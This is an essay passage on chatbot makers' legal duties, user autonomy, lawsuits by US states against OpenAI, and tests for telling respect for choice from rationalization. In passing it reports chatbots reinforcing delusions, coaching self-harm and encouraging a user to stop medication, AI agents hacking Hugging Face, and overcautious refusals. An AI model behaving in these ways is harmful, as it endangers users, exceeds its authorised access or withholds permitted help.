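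A referral can help a user even if the company makes it partly to protect itself legally, as it helped the man who lived near the crisis centre. A clumsy refusal may also have no legal motive, since a model can misread a harmless remark. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", which concedes that some of its restrictions protected nobody.

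### Weighing the two errors

A provider can restrict too little or too much, and different people pay for each mistake.

| | Too little restriction | Too much restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | People in crisis, people with delusions, patients who get bad advice, and their families | Lonely people, people without access to care, writers, and adults with ordinary questions |
| How many | Probably few, though nobody has a reliable count | Probably many, most of whom lose a little |
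| Can it be undone? | Not a death; sometimes a broken friendship or a bad decision | Usually, because the company can restore a feature; not if someone comes to harm after losing support |
| Who finds out | Families, courts and the press | Often only the user |

The difference in reversibility is a good reason for caution when the danger is death, but it is not decisive, because excessive restriction can also lead to deaths. If a chatbot cuts off a suicidal man who has nobody else to talk to, he may die, and his family may never know that a different reply could have helped him. Lawsuits therefore give a lopsided picture of the harm. A company can expect a claim over a harmful answer, but hardly anyone sues over a comforting conversation that never took place. Revenue gives companies an opposing incentive to keep people talking, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to balance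 at the point that is best for users.

Adding up gains and losses can favour letting a few people die to spare many others a loss too small to notice. Suppose a million people use a companion chatbot. Ten of them die, and the rest become 6 points less lonely on a 100-point scale. If each death counts as a loss of 100 points, the average benefit is still 5.999 points, so the product looks excellent. Now suppose a redesign would prevent all ten deaths but make the chatbot slightly less comforting, so that each user would lose a hundredth of a point. The total loss would be 10,000 points and the total gain only about 1,000, so by this method the company should reject the redesign.

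Counting a death as a million points would reverse the answer. The answer would then depend on the value we chose for a death, which no experiment on loneliness can determine.

Scanlon rejects this kind of adding up. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, he imagines a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks during a World Cup broadcast. Rescuing him means interrupting the match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable.

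Defenders of user choice can reply that societies do accept rare deaths in exchange for small conveniences. We don't make everyone drive at walking pace, although it would save lives. Each driver gains from faster travel and accepts a small risk, and nobody knows in advance who will die. The same reasoning applies to many decisions about a chatbot's general design, such as whether it should discuss grief or medication at all. Weighing average benefits against average harms is useful in those decisions, provided that the company also looks for a design that keeps the benefit and removes the danger, much as seat belts make driving safer without slowing traffic.

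The argument that restrictions deprive other users of comfort is much weaker once a user's own messages show that he is in danger. He is then like the man in T. M. Scanlon's example who is receiving painful shocks in a television station's transmitter room and can be rescued only by interrupting a match that millions are watching. Other users' comfort doesn't justify leaving the chatbot user in danger, especially since helping him need not interrupt their conversations. Nor does it defeat his family's claim afterwards, just as a carmaker whose cars take millions of people safely to work is still responsible for the one that left the factory with faulty brakes.

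## Laws under which users cannot sign away the provider's duties

A roofer may be willing to work without a harness for an extra $50 a day, but American safety law still requires his employer to protect him from falling, even if he signs a waiver. If he falls, he can usually collect workers' compensation even if he was careless.

Nineteenth-century courts often rejected injured workers' claims on the ground that they had accepted the risk by taking the job. Legislators changed this partly because many workers could not judge the danger or afford to refuse the work. But even a well-informed worker may be better off if nobody can waive protection. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill imagined factory hands who would all prefer a nine-hour day to a ten-hour one at nearly the same wages. Each could gain by working a tenth hour while the others stopped at nine, so without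 a law they might all end up working ten. Similarly, if waivers were valid, most roofing firms would put them in their contracts, and a roofer who wanted a harness would struggle to find a job that provided one. Chatbot users face much the same problem because they can't negotiate the terms of service.

Several laws and bills on chatbots impose duties of this kind. They differ in how much weight they give to the user's own carelessness.

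| Law or bill | Who can enforce it | Does the user's agreement matter? | Does the user's fault matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots | Injured people; the state, through its unfair competition law | A private contract can't override it | It is not a listed defence, but the company can dispute what caused the injury |
| EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | Injured people and their heirs | No | Yes, it can reduce or end compensation |
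| China's rules on human-like AI services, as drafted | Regulators | No general exception for consent | No exception for fault |
| GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, as introduced | Government lawyers | A minor could not consent to use a banned product | Not to whether the company broke the ban |
| AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, as introduced | Governments and injured people | It would restrict waivers | The company could still dispute what caused the injury |

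### California's SB 243

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, which may include ChatGPT. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. The company must also publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not a person.

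Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. These rights are hard to sign away because, under California's Civil Code, a private agreement can't override a law that exists for a public reason, and a contract can't excuse a company from responsibility for breaking the law.

The duties are fairly modest. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so a duty to make referrals might have added little in his case. The duty to prevent harmful content is more demanding, but the law requires only a protocol for preventing it and doesn't require that the protocol work in every conversation. Because the rules for minors apply only when the company knows a user's age, a company has fewer duties if it avoids finding out.

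### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it comes too late for the families now suing. It counts software as a product, a classification OpenAI disputes in the American cases. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so someone who developed psychosis after months of conversation with a chatbot could have a claim without bodily injury.

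Under the directive, no contract can limit or exclude the maker's liability to an injured person, so a $100 cap in the terms of service would have no effect on such a claim. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but the maker still owes the full amount if a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the harm. OpenAI's argument about the "failure of others" to respond to Adam's distress therefore could not reduce what it owed under the directive, although OpenAI could try to show that its product was not a cause at all.

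Providers have a better argument in the directive's preamble, which states that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the older directive that bad advice in a column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong answer about medication is also just information. An injured user could reply that the defect lies in the software, which wrote the answer for her and whose training may have made it too agreeable. Courts will have to decide which argument is stronger.

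### China's rules and the bills in Congress

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025 that was much more intrusive than California's law. Under the draft, if a user said he intended to kill himself, an employee would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact his guardian or emergency contact. The draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It barred companies from obstructing a user who wanted to leave, which would rule out the emotional pressure that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps' replies to users who said goodbye.

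In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and make companies verify every user's age. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Without such a law, courts have to decide state by state whether AI systems are products.

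Neither bill appears to have become law. In October 2026, Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach said that members of Congress had submitted more than 150 bills on the subject and that the vast majority had not had a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). He called it "foolish" to wait for them.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

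Kobach and other attorneys general are using consumer protection laws that are much older than chatbots. EPIC, a privacy group, writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption." Kentucky sued Character.AI in early 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

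Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. Four of the ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, two negligence, two product liability, one fraudulent misrepresentation and one public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

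On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found that their complaints have long passages in common. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it had no good basis for saying so. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states also accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and coaching some users to harm themselves or others. They ask for penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works.

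Texas then filed its own deception suit. Oregon sued for at least $2.035 billion on 17 November, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

In a deception claim, the alleged wrong is the company's statement to the public. The state generally has to show that the statement was likely to mislead people, which it can do without showing how any one user behaved. Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, said in an interview that no specific incident in Oregon had led to his suit, according to KLCC. A family has to prove what happened to their son, which lets the company examine his messages and history, but the company has much less reason to do so when a state sues over advertising.

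An individual's contract doesn't bind the state, because the state never signed it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), an employee had agreed to arbitrate disputes with his employer. The US Supreme Court held that the federal agency enforcing employment discrimination law could still sue the employer, and could even seek compensation for the employee.

The terms of service may still matter as evidence. The *Complaint* from the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) alleges that OpenAI's posts presented ChatGPT as an aid in managing health care, and that its advertisements did not disclose that the chatbot can be wrong. OpenAI could point to the warnings in its terms and inside the app. The question would then be whether those warnings corrected the impression the advertisements gave, which is harder to show if hardly anyone reads them.

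The deception claims depend least on what users did, since OpenAI could raise users' conduct against the other counts. Negligence and product liability claims require proof that ChatGPT caused harm, so OpenAI could argue that users' own decisions were the cause. It could also repeat its argument, reported by Field, that ChatGPT is not a product. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health, and courts disagree about whether selling a harmful product counts. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far.

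California's suit of 16 November has even less to do with users' choices, since no chatbot user asked for the hack that preceded it. OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, and the suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

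### OpenAI's response

OpenAI says it has built protections for minors into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. After Florida sued, it pointed to its age prediction and parental controls, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. In October it added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it, Levy reports. These figures support the claim that ChatGPT is useful to most teenagers, but they are weak evidence about the few who confide in it for hours.

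In these statements, unlike in the Raine case, OpenAI didn't blame users for misusing the product, perhaps because a misuse argument would not rebut a charge of deception. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a reasonable request, since a firm that adds safeguards alone may lose customers to one that does not. But it concerns future rules and does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own product.

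Altman has made a broader appeal to choice. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, quoted him as telling Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits and "people having the agency". According to HPPR, she replied, "We refuse to accept that." Altman may be right that a useful technology is worth some harm, as cars are, but people can exercise agency over a risk only if they know about it, and the states allege that OpenAI misinformed them.

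### What the Meta settlement adds

The states had recently taken a similar case to trial against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to addict children, knew the risks and hid them. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to settle on 26 August 2026, in the second week of the trial, subject to a judge's approval. TPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) puts the cost at up to $17 billion over ten years. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports Meta's own figure of about $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube taking similar steps.

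Under the settlement, Meta limits under-18s to two hours a day by default and locks them out from midnight to 6 a.m. These limits don't apply to adults. Only a parent can lift either limit, so minors can't waive these protections themselves.

Evidence from the trial shows why the states wanted defaults. The head of Instagram had publicly promoted a feature called "Take a Break", but an internal document showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. A company can truthfully say that it offers such a tool while nearly everyone remains unprotected. ChatGPT's break reminders appear by default, so this figure does not show that they fail. But it is a reason to ask how many families have linked their accounts before giving OpenAI much credit for its parental controls.

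Meta also accepted an independent auditor and an order not to make misleading statements about its safety features. National Law Review points out that the states can enforce that order directly, without proving a new violation of consumer law each time. If OpenAI agreed to a similar order, a false assurance to parents about its alerts could immediately put the company in breach.

Meta's settlement doesn't bind OpenAI, and it isn't a legal precedent because no court ruled on the merits. It mainly affects bargaining. Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* suggests that attorneys general feel emboldened to press for concessions. The settlement also offers one answer to OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. If Meta's main rivals accept similar terms, Meta's payments rise and the two-hour limit falls to one hour. Meta therefore doesn't have to follow the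 strictest rules while its competitors avoid them.

### Competent adults who would rather waive

Suppose a 40-year-old novelist wants a chatbot with no filters and is willing to give up his right to sue to get it. If courts will not enforce his waiver, companies may charge him more or refuse to sell him the chatbot. A rule against such waivers is hard paternalism to the extent that it is meant for his own good, because he understands the bargain and wants it.

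These laws still leave users some freedom. The EU directive makes makers liable for defective chatbots but doesn't forbid unfiltered ones. Whether a chatbot is defective depends partly on how its maker presents it. People could not expect a tool clearly labelled for writing horror fiction to behave like a counsellor. John Stuart Mill accepted in *On Liberty* that the state may make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs, even though the workers agreed to take them.

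Still, the novelist loses something. Supporters of these duties have to argue that his loss is worth accepting because, if waivers were valid, companies would put them in everyone's terms of service, including for users who never read the terms.

The objection is much stronger against the Chinese draft. If an adult told a companion chatbot that he wanted to die, a stranger could join the conversation and a relative could be told, even without his consent. OpenAI's trusted-contact feature leaves that decision to the user. Some people would keep quiet about suicidal thoughts to avoid the intervention, so the rule can't help them.

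### Pressure to refuse

Duties that users can't waive may also make chatbots overcautious. Under SB 243 a company could owe $1,000 for each violation, and even a careful user can't release it from that liability, so its lawyers may prefer a chatbot that ends any conversation about death. From July 2027 the law also requires companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the past year, which could encourage them to make some referrals only so they can report them.

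SB 243 allows a company to keep its chatbot talking while it refers the user to help, as in the protocol written with clinicians that Goel and colleagues tested. But none of these laws clearly gives a lonely person a legal claim if their chatbot starts responding coldly. Legislators could partly correct this by giving legal protection to companies that follow a tested protocol and asking them to report whether people got help.

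### Free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what these laws can require. Governments have the most freedom to regulate advertising, because the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. Courts also usually let governments require a business to state plain facts about its product, such as that a chatbot is not human. The states' deception claims and SB 243's notices are therefore fairly safe from First Amendment challenges.

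Restrictions on what a chatbot may discuss are harder to defend. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because games are protected speech and the state had not shown that they caused harm. A company could compare a companion chatbot's stories to those games. Supporters of regulation can answer that a chatbot, unlike a game, writes for one person, and that the evidence of harm may prove stronger for chatbots.

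Age checks also burden adults. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages, reasoning that minors have no right to see that material. Most conversations with companion chatbots are not pornographic, so the GUARD Act would need a different justification for requiring every adult to prove their age before having one.

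## Tests for telling respect for autonomy from rationalization

Laws such as SB 243 apply to a company whatever it thinks about its users' freedom. Outside those laws, people often have to decide whether to believe a company that says it left a decision to its users out of respect for them. People who rationalize usually believe what they say, so finding out whether the company's staff are lying is not enough.

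### Sincere people rationalize too

*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes a woman, Dana, who buys a newspaper. The seller gives her a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once, but as she walks away she reasons that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he has sold her wet papers before, and that almost everyone would keep the money. If she had seen him make the same mistake with another customer, she would have thought it plainly wrong for that customer to keep the money.

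Schwitzgebel and Ellis hold that someone rationalizes when she favours a conclusion because of something that is poor evidence for it, such as self-interest, and the same thing then biases her search for reasons. They exclude deliberate lies, but Dana isn't lying. Her wish to keep the $20 makes her want to find that she may keep it and makes her easy to convince, yet she doesn't mention that wish in any of the reasons she gives.

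Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is often harmless. If ice cream manufacturers publish a study showing that ice cream adds three years to people's lives, a reader may fairly assume that it has a flaw and go looking for one, because the source is a good reason for doubt.

The philosopher Jesse Summers likewise treats rationalization as sincere, and adds in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc* (2016) that a rationalized explanation can be true. An addict leaving a party early says he is going to see a friend, which is true, but the friend is his drug dealer. "The user chose" can be incomplete in the same way. A man may really have chosen to stop his medication, but a better explanation would include the chatbot that spent weeks encouraging him to stop.

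People can also come to believe in a reason that had nothing to do with what they did. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, cites an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Those who thought they had chosen Greece began to like it more. Executives who launched a companion feature to raise revenue could similarly come to believe firmly in users' freedom to have it.

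Cushman, a psychologist, thinks rationalization is useful on average. Instincts and customs often guide people well, so someone who works out which beliefs would have justified an instinctive act may learn something true. A baby who instinctively backs away from a high edge can conclude that heights are dangerous. Companies can learn less from their own conduct this way. Instincts about heights evolved because falling kills, whereas companies tend to repeat whatever sells. Sales are a good guide to users' interests only if users can tell whether a product is good for them and stop using it when it isn't.

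Decent people can keep a bad practice going for years. *Business as usual*, a review of corruption in organisations, notes that the frauds at Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat mostly required the knowing cooperation of many employees who gave to charity and cared for their children. It argues that rationalization helps explain how they took part.

Some employees may not be rationalizing. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine that Dana, having persuaded herself that she may keep the $20, later sees a man keep extra change from a café and infers that he may keep it too. Her new inference is sound, but it relies on her earlier mistaken belief. Similarly, a new employee might apply a rule about adult users in good faith even though her predecessors adopted it for the money. Her honesty would be weak evidence of why the company has the rule.

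### A bad motive can accompany a good reason

Schwitzgebel (2007) points out in *What is "Rationalization"?* that a person with a sound justification may still be rationalizing. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug because its manufacturer pays him a commission, then defends his choice by citing trials that do show it is the best treatment. His patient should still take the drug, but the hospital should check his other prescriptions.

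Whether a provider's reason is sound is a separate question from whether it is the provider's real reason. A calm adult may have good reason to talk about death with a chatbot, however much the provider earns from the conversation. A provider that sincerely believes adults always know what they want is still wrong, and its sincerity does not help anyone who is hurt as a result.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that philosophers' motives matter and that judging their arguments alone isn't enough. A rationalizer conceals what really supports her belief, often from herself, so critics can't challenge it. If they refute the reason she gave, she looks for another and keeps the belief.

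People outside a company cannot check every decision it makes about its chatbot, so they have to take some of its motives on trust. A company that leaves users alone out of respect has reason to reconsider when it learns that they misunderstood a risk, while one that does so for revenue has reason to find a new argument for leaving them alone. A family can win a negligence claim without proving a bad motive, but in California motive can affect punitive damages, which require malice, oppression or fraud.

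### Seven questions to ask a provider

Seven tests can help to show whether respect for users' choices is a provider's real reason:

- Consistency: does the provider honour choice when that costs it something?
- Investment: has it paid to make choices informed and easy to reverse?
- Timing: did it state the principle before the harm, or first in its defence?
- Match: do its internal documents give the same reason?
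- Response to evidence: what finding would change its policy?
- Reversal: would it accept the same argument from its own supplier?
- Uptake: after harm, does it repair and redesign, or say that the user's choice ends the matter?

The consistency test has a basis in the philosopher Grant Rozeboom's published work on corporate sincerity. The tests of response and reversal adapt two questions that Schwitzgebel and Ellis ask about individuals. They ask whether Dana would have stayed just as confident if the reasons she gave had not been available, and whether those reasons would have satisfied her if she had not wanted the money. They treat the answers as symptoms rather than proof, because even a biased person sometimes gives up a conclusion for lack of a plausible reason, and sometimes finds a reason that would convince anybody.

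The tests of timing and match follow from the definition of rationalization, in which someone looks for reasons after the fact and the stated reason differs from the real one. The tests of investment and uptake are new here, though they fit Scanlon's view that a choice counts against someone only if others gave them good enough conditions for choosing. Applying the whole set to chatbot companies is also new, and nobody has tried the tests on companies whose motives are already known.

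### Consistency and investment

In *Corporate Sincerity*, Rozeboom (2025) considers a company sincere if it presents itself as valuing something and that value actually guides what it says or does. He discusses Hobby Lobby, an American retailer that asked for a religious exemption from a law requiring it to subsidise certain contraceptives for its employees. Its supporters pointed out that it closed all its stores on Sundays and gave widely to religious charities. Its critics pointed to what Rozeboom describes as nearly a decade of smuggling historical artefacts from Iraq, despite the biblical rule against theft.

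A chatbot provider could give evidence that it respects autonomy by offering choices that may lose it money, such as letting users switch off the features that keep them talking or easily move their stored conversations to a competitor. In the same way, a shop that closes on Sundays gives better evidence of its owner's faith than a statement would, because it loses money every week by closing. Anyone applying the consistency test needs a list of what users can and can't change, and an idea of who gains from each rule.

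A single rule seldom shows whether someone is rationalizing. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a 2002 experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, who asked people to assess college applicants. Participants who scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to call test scores more important when a Black applicant had low test scores and excellent school grades, and to call grades more important when the applicant had high test scores and mediocre grades. A fair-minded person could hold either opinion, so only the switch between them suggests prejudice.

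The consistency test misleads when two choices look alike but differ in a way that matters. A provider may look inconsistent if it lets adults talk about dangerous hobbies but won't give them song lyrics. The difference is that sharing the lyrics affects the songwriter, who has not agreed to give her work away.

A provider that respects its users' choices has a reason to invest in improving them. The best evidence of this respect is what the provider spent or gave up so that users would understand a risk and could change their minds, along with a measure of whether they understood it. For example, a provider might test whether users can explain a warning after reading it, or let them return to an earlier version of a chatbot if they dislike an update.

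FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* lists measures that OpenAI has taken, including work with more than 170 mental health experts, a council of advisers on well-being, and a system that sends sensitive conversations to models with stronger safeguards. It reports that these measures have reduced inappropriate responses. The efforts are substantial, but they mostly aim to protect users, and a provider can do that without informing them of the risks. The number of experts involved therefore doesn't show how much users know about those risks.

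A promise to spend money is even weaker evidence. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states suing OpenAI allege that it broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and they call the pledge part of a façade of safety. To check such a promise, an outsider would have to compare it with the company's accounts. The test should also allow for a company's size, because a start-up with ten employees can't pay for large trials.

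### Timing and match

One test is whether a company appealed to autonomy before anyone was hurt. If it didn't, it may have sought out that reason afterwards to justify itself. The date of a single statement can mislead, because the company may have expressed the same idea earlier. Altman published his statement about treating adults like adults three weeks after the Raines sued him, but OpenAI had already complained of "AI paternalism" that February.

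The timing of a company's statements can also count against it. On the same day as Altman's statement, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) said the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. Ten weeks later, OpenAI's lawyers blamed a 16-year-old's death on his misuse of its chatbot.

The timing of a company's statement about user autonomy doesn't prove whether the statement is sincere. An honest company may state its view only after a problem appears, because few companies write down principles for problems they haven't thought of. A company can also publish a vague sentence about respecting its users in its first week and cite it in every later dispute. An early statement is stronger evidence if it is specific enough to rule something out.

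The match test is the most direct of the seven because it compares a company's public reason for a decision with what people inside the company wrote when they made it. Useful records include launch reviews, emails, and notes of who objected and what happened next. In the tobacco cases, notes from the lawyers' mock trials revealed more about their strategy than millions of words spoken in court.

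Still, a memo records only what its author thought. An employee whose job is to forecast revenue will write about revenue, even if her colleagues spent weeks discussing users' rights. Some of the most important discussions may have been spoken and never written down, or held with lawyers, whose advice usually stays confidential.

Reasons can also change. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call it "basis shifting" when someone adopts an opinion out of bias, then finds good grounds for it and comes to hold it on those grounds. A company might offer romantic chatbots for the money in 2024 and by 2026 have solid research showing that informed adults are glad to have them. A memo from 2024 would then be a poor guide to the company's present reason. But a company that says its reason has changed should be able to say what it learned and when.

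### Response to evidence and reversal

An appeal to choice usually depends on factual claims, such as that users understand a risk and can stop when they want to. A provider that relies on those claims should be able to say in advance what evidence would show they were wrong. For example, it might announce that it will withdraw a companion chatbot's most affectionate setting if a trial finds that more than a stated share of the adults who use it want to stop and can't.

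Schwitzgebel and Ellis discuss a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people heard about an adult brother and sister who secretly slept together once and came to no harm. Most participants condemned it. A participant might mention birth defects, then switch to the damage to the couple's relationship when told that they had used contraception. When that reason also failed, she would look for another, and in the end say that she just knew it was wrong. Psychologists disagree about how to interpret the results. But if a company keeps a policy unchanged while its reasons for the policy change, those reasons are probably not why it keeps the policy.

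It can be reasonable to keep a commitment despite evidence that it causes harm. A person who believes in free speech, for example, does not have to name a level of harm at which they would support censorship. A provider could take the same position on letting adults discuss suicide, but not on flattery, because nobody has a principle that requires a chatbot to flatter people who asked for an honest opinion. Court filings are a poor source for this test because they tend to list every available defence.

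The reversal test, which comes from Dana's double standard about the other customer, is to check whether a company would accept its own defence if it were the customer harmed. Suppose a firm that stores OpenAI's data loses some of it through a fault that its own software had flagged for months. The firm replies that OpenAI accepted its terms and kept using the service. If OpenAI would sue anyway, it doesn't believe that accepting terms settles who is to blame.

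To apply this test, outsiders would need the contracts a provider signs as a customer and the complaints it has made against suppliers. Imagining the supplier's excuse is easier and can expose a weak argument, but it only lets them guess what the provider would do.

A provider that passes this test may still be treating users unfairly. Large companies often accept tight limits on a supplier's liability because they have lawyers to negotiate the price and insurers to cover the loss. A lonely person using a chatbot has neither. The test is more useful when a provider fails it, since an argument that a well-advised company would reject is unlikely to be fair to a lonely user.

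### Uptake after harm

Respect for a user's choice is no reason to leave a fault unfixed in the product that harmed them. A ski resort's operator may think that a skier took a foolish risk and still want to know why the barrier gave way. If a provider's only response to a user's death is that the user made their own choice, it is treating that choice as a reason not to investigate.

The evidence for uptake is a record of what the provider changed, when, and whether the change worked. The record should include what the provider did for the people already harmed, because a redesign helps only later users.

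An honest company may delay a repair because its lawyers fear it will look like an admission of fault. That fear is partly misplaced, since American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence. A redesign can also make a provider look better than it is, because publicity or a lawsuit can force one on a company that cares little about its users. And a redesign that simply removes an option may reduce harm without showing any respect for choice.

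### The tests applied to four decisions by OpenAI

The table covers OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit, its shelved adult mode, its rules on medical advice (which rank below its rules on copyright), and its removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. "Unknown" means the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Test | Raine answer | Adult mode | Medical advice | Removal of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
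| Consistency | Fail: OpenAI says teenagers need safety before freedom, but blamed a 16-year-old for misuse | Unknown: OpenAI dropped the plan when it looked costly, but safety problems came up at the same time | Unknown: copyright has stricter limits, but they protect songwriters as well as OpenAI | Fail: OpenAI took away a model that some adults wanted, citing low use |
| Investment | Fail: before Adam died, OpenAI neither checked ages nor offered parental controls | Unknown: OpenAI paid for age checks, but the mode never reached users | Fail: the warning about professional advice is in terms that few people read | Fail: subscribers had 15 days' notice and no way back within ChatGPT |
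| Timing | Pass: by OpenAI's account, its terms already banned what Adam did | Pass: OpenAI stated the principle before anyone could claim harm from the mode | Pass: OpenAI published the ranking of its rules before Bowen Wan died | Pass: OpenAI gave its reasons before it removed the model |
| Match | Unknown: the records of GPT-4o's safety testing are not public | Unknown: unnamed sources described worries about safety and profit, but no documents are public | Unknown: OpenAI lists legal protection among its aims, but not how much it counted here | Unknown: OpenAI cited low use, and outsiders can't tell whether the lawsuits mattered |
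| Response to evidence | Unknown: OpenAI does not appear to have said what would make it drop the argument | Pass: OpenAI shelved the mode after poor test results and warnings from advisers | Unknown: OpenAI does not appear to have said what finding would make the rule stricter | Pass: OpenAI had brought the model back once, after users protested |
| Reversal | Unknown: would OpenAI accept a misuse defence from a supplier that had detected the danger? | Unknown: would it let a supplier drop a promised feature on these grounds? | Unknown: would it excuse bad advice from a consultant because of a general disclaimer? | Unknown: would it accept 15 days' notice from a supplier it relied on? |
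| Uptake | Pass: OpenAI added protections for teenagers and people in crisis while fighting the suit | Unknown: the mode never launched, so there was no harm to repair | Unknown: OpenAI points to better models, but not to a change in the rule | Unknown: OpenAI says newer models have the warmth users wanted, but how those users fared is unclear |

The failures in the Raine column suggest that OpenAI's lawyers used an argument that conflicted with what the company had told parents. They don't show that OpenAI's respect for adults' autonomy is insincere, because they concern a minor. The pass for uptake should be qualified, because the Youth AI Safety Institute later found that most of the parental alerts it tried to trigger never arrived.

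The adult mode has no known failures, but five of its seven results are unknown, so this is weak evidence of sincerity. OpenAI changed its plan when tests went badly, but a company that cared only about its reputation could have done the same at the same point.

Of the results on medical advice, OpenAI's failure on the investment test matters most to patients, whatever the company's motive for the ranking. OpenAI could fix this without a stricter rule by giving specific warnings in the conversation.

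OpenAI's failure on two tests shows that it does not treat adults' wishes as decisive when it has other priorities. It doesn't show that withdrawing GPT-4o was wrong, since companies often drop unpopular products and this one may have been dangerous. Even the pass for response to evidence is generous, because the low use that OpenAI cited in 2026 was partly a result of its own decision to offer the model only to subscribers.

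Adding up the results would be misleading. The timing test produced four passes mainly because OpenAI publishes a lot about its principles, while the match test, which would reveal much more, produced no answer.

### Needle exchanges

The tests would be useless if they failed everyone who talked about choice, so it helps to try them on an organisation whose respect for choice looks genuine, such as a needle exchange. Needle exchanges give clean syringes to people who inject drugs, so that they don't catch HIV or hepatitis by sharing. They are a form of harm reduction, which aims to make drug use less dangerous without requiring anyone to stop.

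A typical syringe exchange does well on consistency. It serves people who have turned down treatment, though this often brings complaints from neighbours and threats to its funding. Its staff also help clients who decide to quit, even though the exchange then loses them. It also invests in its clients' choices. Besides syringes, many exchanges offer advice on avoiding an overdose, tests for infections, referrals to treatment, and naloxone, a drug that can reverse an opioid overdose.

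A needle exchange adopts the principle of respecting autonomy well before any particular injury, because it exists to help people who have not stopped using drugs. The case for it also depends on evidence, since an exchange that made infections more common would defeat its main purpose. Each organisation's internal documents would still need to be checked against the reason it gives publicly.

Suppose a manufacturer sent a needle exchange contaminated syringes and argued that the clients had chosen to inject. The exchange would surely reject that excuse, and wouldn't expect its clients to accept it either. When a client overdoses, staff try to revive him and call an ambulance, even though he chose to inject.

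A needle exchange cites a person's choice to explain why it helps them even though they still take drugs, whereas a company that cites a user's choice in court is usually explaining why it owes the user nothing. Both can use the same words, so it helps to ask which purpose a speaker has before applying any of the tests.

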